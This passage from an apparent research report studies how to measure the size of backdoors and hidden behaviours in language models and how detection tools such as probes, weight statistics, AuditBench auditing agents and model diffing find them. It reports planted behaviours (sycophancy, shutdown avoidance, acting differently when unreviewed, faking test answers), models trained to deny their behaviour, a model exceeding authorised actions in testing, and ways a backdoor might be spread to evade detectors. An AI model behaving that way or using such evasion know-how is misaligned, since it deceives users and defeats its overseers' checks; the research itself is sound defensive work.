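1. The probe reads the network's activity at the last token of the trigger. If the target text comes next, the network must already be preparing it there, so the probe has a strong signal. If the text can come much later, the network may have little to prepare yet.
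2. The position also affects the attack success rate. Backdoors with immediate text must have had higher rates on average, since otherwise the weak correlations inside the two groups could not combine into a strong one.
3. A chart of all the backdoors therefore has one cluster with high attack success and high ROC-AUC, and another with both lower. A line through the two clusters slopes steeply upwards.
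4. Inside each cluster, where the position is the same for every backdoor, most of the slope disappears.

A small made-up example has the same pattern. Three backdoors with random positions work 50%, 60% and 70% of the time and have ROC-AUCs of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.87. Three with immediate text work 90%, 95% and 100% of the time and have ROC-AUCs of 0.998, 0.997 and 0.999. The correlation between how often a backdoor works and its ROC-AUC is 0.92 across all six, but −0.5 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

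The position of the text is a confounder, meaning that it influences both quantities and makes them appear related. Reese and colleagues conclude that position matters more for detection by probes than the final attack success rate does.

Attack success could still have an effect despite this split. In the immediate group, nearly every probe was close to perfect, so the correlation of 0.48 is based on differences of a few thousandths. If attack success also varied little within each group, that would weaken the correlations further. The labelling also made the probe's task harder when a backdoor often failed. A triggered input counted as positive only if the target text appeared within the next 50 tokens, so the probe had to separate triggered inputs that worked from those that did not, rather than just recognise the trigger. A cleaner experiment would keep the position fixed and vary attack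 success, for example by changing the number of poisoned training examples.

### Effect size against the five requirements

Researchers can measure the effect size of a planted behaviour without using the detector being tested, by running the model on triggered inputs and counting how often the behaviour appears. They need many runs to measure it accurately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. That is 21%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 35%. With 1,000 runs at the same rate, the interval would be about 18% to 23%.

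When an investigator compares rates, detection rises reliably with effect size. This is partly true by construction, as is the relationship between detection and trigger rarity in random sampling. For detectors that examine the network, the TrojAI results range from almost no change to a drop from perfect detection to chance. Nobody has yet measured the points in between.

Effect size does worst on the requirement that flaws of equal size be about equally detectable. Moving the target text changed the probes' ROC-AUC by 0.13 on average, far more than it varied within either group. In the saboteur audit, a human caught two models whose average scores matched those of benign models. A model that made only plausible mistakes could have the same average and escape detection.

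How well the size of a behaviour change reflects danger depends on how the change is measured. A difference in rates, measured on the prompts a model receives in use, gives the frequency part of expected harm, and graded severity gives a rough idea of the harm per act. The attack success rate leaves out how often the trigger appears, so a backdoor can have a 100% success rate and still do no harm if nobody ever supplies its trigger.

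Researchers can measure how often an accidental behaviour occurs, but they often have no clean model to compare against, because the behaviour arose in the same training that produced the model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* avoids this problem by comparing how one model answers two versions of the same inputs. This works for a bias towards or against a stated concept, such as the Spanish language. It would not measure the size of a general habit, such as flattering users slightly in most conversations, unless researchers could agree on how much flattery to expect from a model without the habit.

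## How many parts of the network are involved

A backdoor might work through a few neurons in one layer, or through slight changes to millions of weights across every layer. Of the four candidates for flaw size, the number of parts involved looks most like crack length, because it describes how far the flaw extends through the object. But this number depends on which parts the inspector counts, and a behaviour that involves more parts can be easier or harder to find.

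### Four ways to count

| What researchers count | How they measure it | Is an unmodified reference model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | Subtract the reference model's weights and count the differences above a cutoff | Yes |
| Rank of the change | Count the independent patterns that make up those differences | Yes, unless the change comes as a separate file |
| Neurons or features the behaviour depends on | Switch parts off, or replace their activity, until the behaviour stops | Not for switching parts off, but it helps in choosing which parts to test |
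| Layers | Apply one of the other methods layer by layer | Depends on the method |

The weights that connect one layer to the next form a grid of numbers. The simplest change to this grid is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which has rank one. The rank of any other change is the smallest number of rank-one changes that add up to it.

Which of two changes is larger can depend on whether size is measured by the number of weights changed or by the rank of the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and a rank-one change can alter all of them. A change to only the diagonal alters just 4,096 weights but has rank 4,096.

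Many developers customise models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The developer chooses the adapter's maximum rank in advance. At rank 16, an adapter for the grid above stores 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter is the difference from the original model, so an inspector doesn't need to subtract the original weights to find what changed.

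An adapter may not use all the patterns its rank allows. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the entropy of the patterns' strengths, which converts to an effective number of patterns. Sixteen equally strong patterns count as 16. If one pattern has 85% of the total strength and the other 15 have 1% each, the effective number is about 2.3.

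Switching parts off can identify different parts of the network than looking for the largest changes. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that made a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, screen prompts for attacks. In the poisoned adapters, a phrase citing a technical standard made the model pass malicious prompts as harmless. Poisoning enlarged the gate projection weights more than any other type. But when Lelle replaced the activity of different parts in the middle and late layers, replacing the down projection's activity had the largest effect, cutting the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. Replacing the gate projection's activity cut it to 10%. Switching parts off can also miss some of the parts involved. If either of two routes through the network is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one route at a time has no effect.

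The number of features counted also depends on the reference model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares a model trained on harmful material with one trained on harmless material from the same field. This cancels out features that shift only because of the subject, such as medicine, which a comparison with the original model would count. The researchers chose the number of features themselves, keeping the 200 that increased most and the 200 that decreased most in each field.

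### Why a higher count can help or hinder detection

Statisticians have a standard model for a weak signal spread over many measurements. Suppose an inspector takes one measurement from each of d components. In a clean network, every measurement is noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A hidden behaviour raises k measurements by μ standard deviations, and the inspector does not know which ones.

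The inspector could add up the squares of all d measurements. In a clean network, this sum averages d and varies by about √(2d). A behaviour that shifts k components by μ adds about kμ², so the test works when kμ² is well above √d. The inspector could instead look only at the largest measurement. The largest of d noise values is usually near √(2 ln d), so a single shifted component stands out when μ is about that size.

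With a million components, √d is 1,000 and √(2 ln d) is about 5.3. If ten components have shifted, the sum-of-squares test needs a μ of about 10, while 5.3 is enough for the largest-value test. If 10,000 have shifted, the sum-of-squares test needs only about 0.3. The largest-value test also needs less than 5.3 when many components shift, because random noise will push some of them higher still. It needs about 3.1 with ten shifted components and 1.0 with 10,000, so it is still more sensitive than the sum-of-squares test with ten and less sensitive with 10,000.

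The table shows the POD for each test at a false-alarm rate of 5% in two cases. In the first, every shifted component moves by 2 standard deviations. In the second, the total change kμ² stays at 4,140, so each component moves less as the number of shifted components, k, grows.

| Components shifted (k) | Largest value, μ = 2 | Sum of squares, μ = 2 | Largest value, kμ² = 4,140 | Sum of squares, kμ² = 4,140 |
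|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | over 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 9% | 9% | over 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 88% | 42% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% | over 99% | 6% | 90% |

When each component shifts by a fixed amount, the largest-value test and the sum-of-squares test both do better as the number of components involved, k, grows. When the total change is fixed, the largest-value test's detection rate falls from nearly 100% to just above its false-alarm rate as k grows, while the sum-of-squares test is unaffected. The number of components alone therefore does not determine how easy a behaviour is to detect, or even whether involving more components makes detection easier or harder.

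An inspector who does not know k can use higher criticism, a test that Donoho and Jin describe in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. Among a million clean measurements, about 1,000 exceed 3.09, with a standard deviation of about 32. Finding 1,200 would be an excess of more than six standard deviations, even if no single measurement is remarkable. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many cutoffs and keeps the largest excess.

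The exact limit of detection is usually written with k = d^(1−β) and μ = √(2r ln d). For very large d, detection is possible when r is above

ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1−β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

and no test works below it. Ten shifted components in a million give β = 5/6, which puts the limit at a μ of about 3.1. Donoho and Jin show that higher criticism reaches this limit. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extend the result to many other kinds of noise.

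This model is an illustration, not a result about hidden behaviours. It assumes that the noise is independent across components and that the inspector knows how large the noise is. The weights of a real network depend on each other, and clean networks differ from one another for many reasons.

### Weight analysis in TrojAI

One weight-analysis method that Reese and colleagues describe works much like the largest-value test. It adds up the weights leading to each possible answer in an image classifier's final layer, then checks whether one total is an outlier. A trigger that sends every kind of image to the same answer tends to make that answer's total unusually high. The method can work without a reference model, though a collection of clean and trojaned networks helps set the threshold.

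Other detectors calculate many statistics for each layer and train a classifier on examples of clean and trojaned models. One of them had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the first malware-detection round but 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. Its accuracy fell as the models grew, even when the dataset and trigger type were held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can store a backdoor in many slight weight changes, whereas a small one needs larger changes to individual weights.

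They suggest the decline could also have happened because a larger network yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, or because some network designs show backdoors more clearly than others. Under the statistical model, the sum-of-squares test also needs ten times the total change when a network has 100 times as many components, even if the backdoor involves the same number of components as before. The decline with model size is therefore weak evidence that backdoors in large models are more spread out.

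Subtracting a reference model's weights before classifying raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round. In four other rounds, it changed the ROC-AUC by 0.03 or less.

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's makes sense only if both models started from the same weights. Networks trained from different random weights can arrange equivalent neurons in different orders, so comparing them weight by weight is of little use. Sorting each layer's weights by value before classifying raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit recognisers trained from scratch. But sorting also discards each weight's position, and it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one type of classifier in a TrojAI round.

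Reese and colleagues also studied how much of a network's capacity a trojan uses. In one set of simulations, networks with six hidden layers of eight neurons sorted coloured dots on a plane into two classes. The trojan was a region of dots with the wrong label. The researchers recorded which neurons were active for each dot and measured how fully each layer used its possible patterns of activity.

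When the trojan region was 2.25 times as large, the difference from the clean network was 2.24 times as large for one class and 2.37 times as large for the other. A size measure should be proportional in this way, but the result compares only two trojans. Size here was also the extent of the mislabelled region, which is closer to the share of inputs affected than to the number of neurons involved. For a trojan in a more complex spiral pattern, the difference was only about 0.03, while retraining the same network could change the measurement by about 0.5.

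The team then applied a similar measurement at 286 points in ResNet101, a much larger image classifier. Three trojaned models had values that the one clean model lacked, and those values came from a few units near the input. The comparison gives inspectors a place to look, but four models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Adapters of different rank

Lelle varied adapter rank directly and measured detection. The detector used a single statistic, which measures how much the size of the change varies between the weight grids in an adapter.

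| Adapter rank | Attack success with 25 poisoned examples | ROC-AUC | Clean and poisoned adapters compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 1.000 | 3 and 3 |
| 16 | 100% | 1.000 | 4 and 30 |
| 32 | 100% | 1.000 | 3 and 3 |

Detection was perfect at every rank, so the results don't show whether rank affects how easy detection is. With only three poisoned and three clean adapters, a useless statistic would score all the poisoned ones above all the clean ones one time in 20. Lelle tried several statistics, which makes a chance success more likely. Rank 8 also weakened the backdoor, so rank and effect size changed together.

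The threshold had to change with rank, because the one set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and use a threshold made for that rank. But the rank applies to the whole adapter, including the part that does its legitimate job. A backdoor in a rank-32 adapter might need only one of the 32 patterns.

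Lelle's results on other models are closer to the statistical illustration. On Llama 3.2 1B, the variation between grids barely distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.56, while the average size of the change separated them perfectly. Poisoning enlarged a few of the Qwen model's grids much more than the rest, but enlarged the Llama model's more evenly. The Qwen backdoor responded mainly to the letters "RFC", and the Llama backdoor to almost any prompt that began with "per". Lelle suggests that a narrow trigger may produce a concentrated change and a broad trigger a spread-out one, but treats this as a hypothesis because the Llama comparison had only six adapters. On a larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the variation between grids had a ROC-AUC of 0.65, and the adapters' random starting values caused more variation than the poisoning did.

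Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues put each adapter in a single layer and trained a detector on 20 statistics. The detector separated 50 poisoned adapters from 50 clean ones without error in each of three model families. Used alone, a measure of how the change was distributed, the share of its strength in the leading pattern, was more informative than the change's total size. Its average ROC-AUC was between 0.75 and 0.83, compared with 0.57 to 0.61 for total size.

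Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also varied the adapter's rank and layer. They scored how well poisoned and clean cases separated on a scale from 0 to 1, using an average of four rescaled measures and not a detection rate. Increasing the rank from 8 to 32 raised the score from 0.61 to 0.75, while moving a rank-16 adapter from layer 9 to layer 21 raised it from 0.07 to 0.79. Layer therefore mattered more than rank within the range tested. An attacker who knew about the detector might spread the backdoor over more patterns to hide it, though this might make the backdoor less reliable. They did not test this.

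Linear probes give little sign of an effect either. Reese and colleagues found that the use of LoRA correlated only weakly (0.32 to 0.38) with how well a probe detected a backdoor.

### Are accidental behaviours more spread out?

Training on a narrow subject can leave a trace that is easy to read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained to believe false facts, give bad advice, love cats or keep a word secret. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these average differences into words. They also added the differences to the model's activity to see what it would write. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking, it began to turn unrelated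 requests into recipes.

An AI agent given these results identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. For five sets of false facts, the agent given the results did about as well with a less closely matched reference model, an earlier version that had not yet been trained to chat.

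The trace at each token is a single direction in the network's activity. In three models trained on false facts, replacing the activity along that direction with activity from the original model worsened predictions of the training documents. One direction therefore contributed to those predictions, although a direction can involve thousands of neurons.

Ordinary chat training, which is broader, left little or no readable trace. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the trace substantially. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade given for naming the topic. The models still learned the false facts to some extent, though one Llama model learned them noticeably less.

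Minder and colleagues suggest that realistic training would give weaker and more distributed signals. Their measurements support the claim that signals would be weaker, but it is still a guess that they would be more distributed, because a weaker signal could come from a change spread over more components or from a smaller change in the same ones. Averaging over random texts would also hide a behaviour that changes different components on different inputs.

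Some broad behaviours can be controlled through a small number of a network's internal features. Language models trained on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after such training. They tested the 1,000 or so features whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that controlled the misalignment most strongly. Increasing the activity of any one of these made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it reduced misalignment in the trained models. The most influential feature corresponds to a toxic persona, and its activity rose consistently enough to distinguish the misaligned models they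 studied from the aligned ones.

Ten features passed the researchers' filter, but many others may take part. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests why so few can have so much influence. It cites earlier findings that training on different narrow tasks changes overlapping, low-rank parts of the weights, and that separately trained models shift their activity in nearly the same direction. The paper argues that this direction exists before the harmful training. If so, training would only have to strengthen something the model can already do, so it could change few parts even if the behaviour uses many.

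An accidental behaviour could arise in the same way during ordinary training and might then be just as compact. No one knows whether accidental behaviours are usually more spread out than planted ones.

### Does the count work as a flaw size?

Researchers can count the parts involved without using the detector being tested if that detector reads outputs or questions the model. If the detector analyses weights, the measurement is partly circular, because the detector may use the same differences or pattern strengths that determine the count. An adapter's maximum rank avoids this problem, but it is a poor measure of how much of the adapter the backdoor uses.

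Nobody has shown that detection rises or falls steadily with any of the counts. Adapters of equal rank were much easier to separate in one layer than in another, and the same statistic worked on one model and failed on another. To isolate the effect of the count, researchers could plant one backdoor many times, with the same attack success rate and the same total change in the weights, and vary only how many weight grids the change may touch. If the illustration holds, a detector that flags outliers would do worse as the change spread across more grids, while one that adds up all the changes would do about equally well however many grids were involved.

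The number of parts involved in a behaviour has no clear connection with how dangerous the behaviour is. Adjusting a single feature was enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training a model to use a different writing style might change nearly every weight and do no harm.

Accidental behaviours usually have no clean model for comparison, which is also a problem when measuring effect size. Researchers could use an earlier version of the same model, but the difference would include everything else it learned in between. They can switch parts off without a reference model, but only once they know which behaviour to watch for. The number of parts involved may therefore be more useful for describing a behaviour that an inspection has found than for stating in advance what the inspection could miss.

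## Combining the measures, and differences between inspection methods

Trigger probability and attack success rate each leave out what the other measures, so an obvious remedy is to multiply them. Total variation distance, an established quantity in statistics, does this.

### Total variation distance

Suppose a clean model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, while an affected model refuses 70% of the time and complies 30%. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the differences in probability:

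TV = ½·Σ|P(y) − Q(y)|

where P(y) and Q(y) are the two models' probabilities of giving response y. Here the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Identical models have a distance of 0, and models that never give the same response have a distance of 1. If a coin toss decides which model answers and an investigator sees one response, the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + TV/2, which in this case is 60%.

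Researchers can compare two models over many inputs by averaging the distance across them. If the models differ only on triggered inputs, the average equals the trigger probability times the distance on those inputs. For example, if a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000 and produces an otherwise unseen act 80% of the time, the average distance is 0.0008.

### Equal distances that take different effort to detect

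Two behaviours with the same total variation distance can differ greatly in how hard they are to find. Suppose one model adds a malicious link to its answer on 1 prompt in 10,000, which a clean model never does. Its distance is 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001. Suppose another model recommends a particular brand 51% of the time on the 1 prompt in 100 that asks for product advice, compared with 50% for a clean model. Its distance is 0.01 × 0.01, which is also 0.0001.

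An investigator who samples prompts at random needs about 23,000 of them for a 90% chance of seeing the malicious link, and doesn't need a clean model. To detect the brand preference, the investigator must compare how often the two models recommend the brand across all prompts (0.50% and 0.51%). This takes about 10.6 million responses from each model, by the earlier formula for comparing rates. Counting only the prompts that ask for product advice halves that figure. Someone who already suspected the preference could write product questions instead of sampling prompts, and would need about 52,500 answers from each model.

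The two factors in the distance affect detection differently. Halving the trigger probability doubles the number of samples needed to detect either behaviour. Halving the change in output also doubles it for the malicious link, but roughly quadruples it for the brand preference, because the clean model recommends the brand too.

The squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ√(P(y)·Q(y)), works better for sampling, because the number of samples that the best test needs is roughly proportional to the inverse of this distance. Averaged over inputs, the distance is 0.0001 for the malicious link and 0.0000005 for the brand preference, so it correctly ranks the preference as much harder to detect. But it measures only the models' outputs, and a detector that reads weights or internal activity may respond to other differences between the models.

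### Task distance in TrojAI

Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington, who took part in the TrojAI programme, used total variation to explain why some backdoors are easier to detect than others. They compared the task a clean model learns with the task a backdoored model learns, treating each task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs. The "task distance" *d* is the total variation distance between the two. It depends on four quantities:

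- P(B) is the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger would produce the attacker's output.
- κ is how many times more common those inputs are without the trigger than with it, in ordinary data.
- β is the weight that the backdoored task gives to triggered inputs, relative to how common the same inputs are without the trigger. Training on many triggered examples makes β larger.
- Δ is how far the output changes on triggered inputs, from 0 to 1.

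When the backdoored task makes triggered inputs at least as common as they are in ordinary data (κβ ≥ 1), the distance lies between two bounds:

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·P(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·P(B)

The correction Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If training does not overrepresent the trigger, then β = 1/κ and Z = 1. The lower bound then becomes Δ times the probability of a triggered input, which is the product of rarity and output change.

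For a typical planted backdoor, whose trigger is rare in ordinary inputs, task distance instead mostly measures how heavily the attacker poisoned the training data. Suppose the trigger appears in one ordinary input in a million, but in 5% of the inputs in the backdoored task. The upper bound is then 0.05 and the lower bound is smaller by at most 0.000001, so the distance is almost exactly 0.05 whether the trigger changes the output completely or only slightly. A behaviour that arose by accident has no poisoning rate, so this version of the measure would not apply to it.

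The Indiana team also considered imperfect backdoors. A backdoor may respond to near-copies of the trigger, which makes P(B) larger, or change some answers when no trigger is present, which makes β larger. Both increase the task distance, which on the team's theory should make the backdoor easier to detect.

### Which properties affected TrojAI's detectors

TrojAI's analysts studied detectors that did well in the competition, usually those with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85. For each detector, they recorded which models it classified correctly and trained a decision tree to predict those results from the models' properties, such as network design, length of training and kind of trigger. They used the tree to estimate how much each property affected the detector's accuracy.

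In most rounds, the network's design and the source of its training data made little difference. How well the backdoor worked mattered more, but not always in the same direction. In the table, a backdoor is weak if its model scored below a cutoff on triggered examples. The cutoff differed between rounds.

| Round | Detection accuracy, weak backdoors | Detection accuracy, strong backdoors |
|---|---|---|
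| Named entities in text, May 2021 | 73% | 81% |
| Text summaries, January 2022 | 72% | 90% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 75% | 88% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 91% | 72% |

The amount of poisoning also had no consistent effect, although a larger β should make a backdoor easier to find. In a question-answering round, detectors classified 88% of models correctly when the training data contained fewer than 3,108 poisoned examples, and 78% when it contained more. In a round on network traffic, accuracy was 62% with fewer than 15,000 poisoned examples and 94% with more. The poisoning rate had no noticeable effect in a round on Windows malware.

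The kind of trigger sometimes made a large difference to detection accuracy. In the question-answering round, detectors correctly classified 91% of models with word triggers and 77% of those with phrase triggers. In the named-entity round, detectors were least accurate on one kind of word trigger, at 47%. In an image round, some triggers were photo filters that altered the whole picture. Accuracy was more than 20% lower on poisoned models without such a filter than on those with one.

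Which models were hard to classify could also depend on the detector. One team's detectors classified 95% of ResNet50 models correctly, but 67% of MobileNet models. Another team's detectors, tested in the same round, scored 83% on ResNet50 models and 84% on MobileNet models.

These results come from competition data, so the analysts could not vary one property at a time, and they warn that some properties were badly unbalanced. The margins of error are probably also too small. In the August 2022 round, the roughly 10,000 verdicts came from 70 detectors examining the same 144 models. The decision trees matched the detectors' results closely, but the analysts let them grow to any depth, which makes it easy to fit accidental patterns. The reversals between rounds could therefore have several causes, including different detectors and different networks, but they show that a formula fitted in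 one round could give the wrong ranking in another.

### The same behaviours in 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison because it keeps the behaviours the same while varying the training and the tools. It describes 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, with each of 14 behaviours planted in four ways. The behaviours include flattering every user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

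Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 synthetic documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised training showed the model good answers to questions about its behaviour. The other method, KTO, also penalised answers in which it had confessed. Before this training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9%. After KTO, both rates were about 2% or lower.

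An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every configuration 16 times on every model, making 11,648 runs in total.

| What the agent had | Average success |
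|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuations of many raw text fragments | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the role of a user, from many starting points | 53.2% |
| Answers to many prompts, with the opening words forced | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from the auditing agent Petri | 30.9% |
| Responses steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The training method mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and supervised training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained with conversations and KTO. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a size measure based only on a description of the behaviour, such as how often its trigger appears in ordinary prompts, would give each behaviour the same size in both groups.

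Some tools helped only on models trained in one way. Having the model continue raw text raised success to 86.6% on models trained with documents and supervised training, and to 82.6% on those trained with documents and KTO. On models trained with conversations and KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat. The abstract of *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar pattern for a tool that compares a model's weights with those of its original version. The tool helped substantially on AuditBench models trained with documents but performed near the baseline on those trained with conversations.

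The best tool also depended on the behaviour. Models with the Anti-AI Regulation behaviour express scepticism when users discuss specific AI laws. In the version trained with documents and supervised training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words), and 15 by having the model continue raw text. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while developing the tools.

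Models with the Contextual Optimism behaviour give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the tools that read the model's internal activity helped. But when the model wrote messages as a user, some of these invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained with documents and 14 of 16 on the model trained with conversations. Both models had supervised training against confession.

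### Whether every tool ranks the behaviours alike

If detection rises with a shared size measure for every tool, the order of behaviours from easiest to hardest to find must be the same for every tool, apart from ties and chance. The tools can still have different POD curves. One tool might find much smaller behaviours than another, and the two curves might even cross.

Comparing how often two tools find the same behaviours can test the idea of a shared size measure without choosing one first. If one tool reliably found behaviour X more often than Y, and the other reliably found Y more often than X, no single quantity could serve as the size for both tools. That would rule out the four candidates, any formula combining them, and any measure not yet proposed.

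Sheshadri and colleagues give figures for a suggestive pair of behaviours. Models with the Animal Welfare behaviour withhold information when a user might harm animals, and models with the Defer-To-Users behaviour agree with users who are wrong.

| Behaviour | Found with chat only | Found with Petri's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Defer-To-Users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

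With chat alone, Animal Welfare was far easier to find than Defer-To-Users. With Petri's transcripts, Defer-To-Users was found in four more runs than Animal Welfare, but a gap that small could easily be chance. Even if all 64 runs were independent, the gap would need to be about 11 runs to be statistically significant, and the uncertainty is larger than that because the runs come from only four models per behaviour.

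The two behaviours therefore became about equally easy to find, so their order did not clearly reverse. A shared measure of flaw size could still fit these figures if Animal Welfare counted as the larger flaw and Petri's detection curve were nearly flat between the two, at around 60%. That curve might never reach 90%, even for larger flaws, and Petri would then have no a90.

A full test would compare the rankings of all 14 behaviours under all 13 configurations, separately for each type of training. It would have to allow for chance, because 8 successes in 16 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 72%. With 91 pairs of behaviours and 78 pairs of configurations, chance alone would produce many apparent reversals in order. Researchers could fit a model in which all configurations share one ranking of the behaviours, simulate new results from it, and check whether the real data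 contain more reversals than the simulations do.

It would also be useful to know whether detection success depends on how strongly a model shows its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues put each model in 50 scenarios meant to bring out its behaviour and measured the share of responses that clearly showed it. Like the attack success rate, this share measures how often the behaviour appears once the right situation has arisen. A Contextual Optimism model could score highly in scenarios involving an Anthropic researcher and still seem normal in almost every other conversation.

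How often a behaviour appears in ordinary conversation may matter more for an agent that can only chat. Sheshadri and colleagues report that chat reliably exposed flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which appear in nearly every response. It never brought out many of the behaviours that need a particular context, such as the preference for Russia's interests. Plots of success against strength should be separate for each type of training, because the type of training could otherwise create a misleading correlation, as the position of the target text did in TrojAI's study of linear probes.

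### Different methods face different obstacles

Tools can rank behaviours differently because what makes a behaviour hard for one tool to detect may not matter to another. BAIT, a detector that won both of TrojAI's large language model rounds, searches for a backdoor's secret target text instead of its trigger, so a rare trigger is no direct obstacle to it. It tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of the target and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. On 125 models, it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for a trigger and target together. But BAIT relies on the backdoor producing a fixed text, so it would probably be much less useful against a model that writes different insecure code each time.

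*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between methods. The researchers planted five behaviours, including sycophancy and avoiding shutdown, in versions of the language model Qwen3-8B. The behaviours appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. The researchers tried ten kinds of prompt attack on each model and on a matching clean model, and the hidden behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in both.

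They then trained both models on 450 blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, none of which contained the trigger, while allowing only 5% of the trainable parameters to change. The model that already had the behaviour learned it more fully than the clean one in all five cases. If all the parameters can change, the clean model learns the behaviour as fully as the other, and if too few can, neither model learns anything.

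Trigger rarity matters less to this method because the investigator never has to produce the trigger, only to suspect the right behaviour or something close to it. For seven AuditBench behaviours planted in Qwen3-14B, examples on a related topic were enough to separate the affected models from the original, though Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven partly because the models showed them clearly. The format of the behaviour matters too. Laziness (completing only part of a list) was hard to train into all five Qwen3-8B models, including the one that already had it.

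The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, and another team had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered this. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the model reached 64% of the score it reached with all of them free. For two behaviours the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so its POD in practice is unknown.

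Even two methods that compare a model with its original version can detect different changes. In one case in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a method that used a language model to compare answers found that the modified model's answers were much shorter and contained factual errors. A method based on sparse autoencoders instead found a tendency to recommend aggressive financial strategies. Neither method detected that another model assumed its users were women.

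Detection also depends on what the investigator does with a tool's output. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a model that fakes solutions by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. A POD curve for a tool therefore measures the tool and its user together, just as a curve for an ultrasound probe also depends on the inspector.

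### Separate curves, or several measures at once

One way engineers have dealt with unequal flaws is to use a separate curve for each class of flaw. In AuditBench, this would mean 52 curves, one for each combination of tool and training type. Within a single class, one axis may work for several tools.

For example, in *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) trained models on a narrow subject, mixing in increasing amounts of unrelated text, up to two parts for every part on the subject. They then compared two tools for identifying the subject from the model's behaviour on random text. One was the method that Minder and colleagues used to read traces in a model's internal activity. The other, Diff Mining, finds words to which the trained model gives a higher probability than the original model does. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, gives words such as "cake"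 a higher probability even in unrelated text.

Diff Mining found more relevant words than the other tool at every level of dilution, and an AI agent given those words was better at identifying the subject. The share of unrelated text therefore works as a common axis, with a separate curve for each tool. But both tools work in similar ways, and an accidental behaviour has no level of dilution, just as it has no poisoning rate. Kocher and colleagues scored how well the tools identified a subject and did not measure a detection rate, so turning their results into POD curves would require deciding what score counts as success.

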